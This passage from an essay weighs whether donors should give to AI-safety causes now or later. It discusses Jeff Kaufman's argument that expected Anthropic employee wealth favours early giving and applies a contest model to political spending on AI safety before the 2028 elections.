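Mission hedging is an argument for keeping money until it is most useful, but Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, argued for spending it sooner. In December 2025, when investors were discussing a valuation of about $300 billion for Anthropic, he considered giving more than his usual half of his income and donating some of his savings. He expected that many Anthropic employees would soon fund the same work he was funding, leaving the organizations doing it with more money than they could quickly use.

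Kaufman's example was a charity that receives $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A person with $200,000 could give it all this year or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would increase this year's budget by 9% but next year's by only 1%. Kaufman thought early gifts would do the most good if they helped organizations prepare to grow, because hiring and training people takes time.

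The contest model leads to a conclusion about political money similar to Kaufman's about charities. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders add $200 million to the safety side's $80 million before the 2028 elections, roughly what the co-founders would give at the Brockmans' rate. If industry money stayed at $150 million, another $1 million for the safety side would then add 0.08 points, compared with 0.28 today. If the industry also added $200 million, the figure would be 0.09. To have as much effect as giving today, a donor who waits would need the money to grow about 3.5-fold, influence to become about 3.5 times as important, or some combination of the two.

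The result depends almost entirely on how much the new donors give to politics. If they add only $44 million, the amount past giving implies for $50 billion of share sales, another $1 million would still add 0.20 points. If no new donors appear, the model shows that a donor who kept $1 million in cash would add 0.33 points on average over the fast and slow scenarios, slightly more than by spending it today. This is because when shares are fairly priced, the crash that makes other donors poor is the more likely outcome.

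Several people who replied to Kaufman doubted that so much money would come. One observed that few people under 40 have given away millions after suddenly becoming rich, and expected many employees to find reasons to keep what they had meant to donate. Another gave even odds that Anthropic would never list on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed, about seven months before the median date in the prediction market that Kaufman cited. The doubt about employees' generosity remains, despite their large pledges to charity.

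Another reply was that the largest funders should have expected the new money. If they had shifted spending to earlier years until a dollar did equal good in every year, a small donor would gain nothing by hurrying. The writer put funding connected with effective altruism at about $900 million a year, so a tenfold increase like the one in Kaufman's example would require about $8 billion more a year. This is a fair objection to Kaufman's numbers, but it is weaker for politics, because Public First was only a month old when he wrote and no large funder had an established plan for AI elections that it could adjust.

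Kaufman's reason for giving early mostly doesn't apply to donors who want to halt AI development because, as one reader noted, the listing will probably bring little money to campaigns for a halt. These donors may still need to give early if the new money strengthens moderate groups whose proposals compete with a halt.

Early spending may also have effects that outlast the campaign it pays for, because legislators often amend an existing law instead of starting again. A safety requirement passed in 2027 could be the basis for stricter ones in 2029. But an early law can also make better ones harder to pass. If the safety side accepted weak federal rules that overrode state laws, it might need far more money later to replace them. Early spending is therefore most valuable when it helps pass laws that can be strengthened later, or blocks laws that would get in the way of stricter ones.

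Anthropic's employees have less choice than other donors between hedging and giving early, because they cannot sell most of their shares before 2027. Those who also have cash can give it now, and their locked-up shares will still serve as a hedge.
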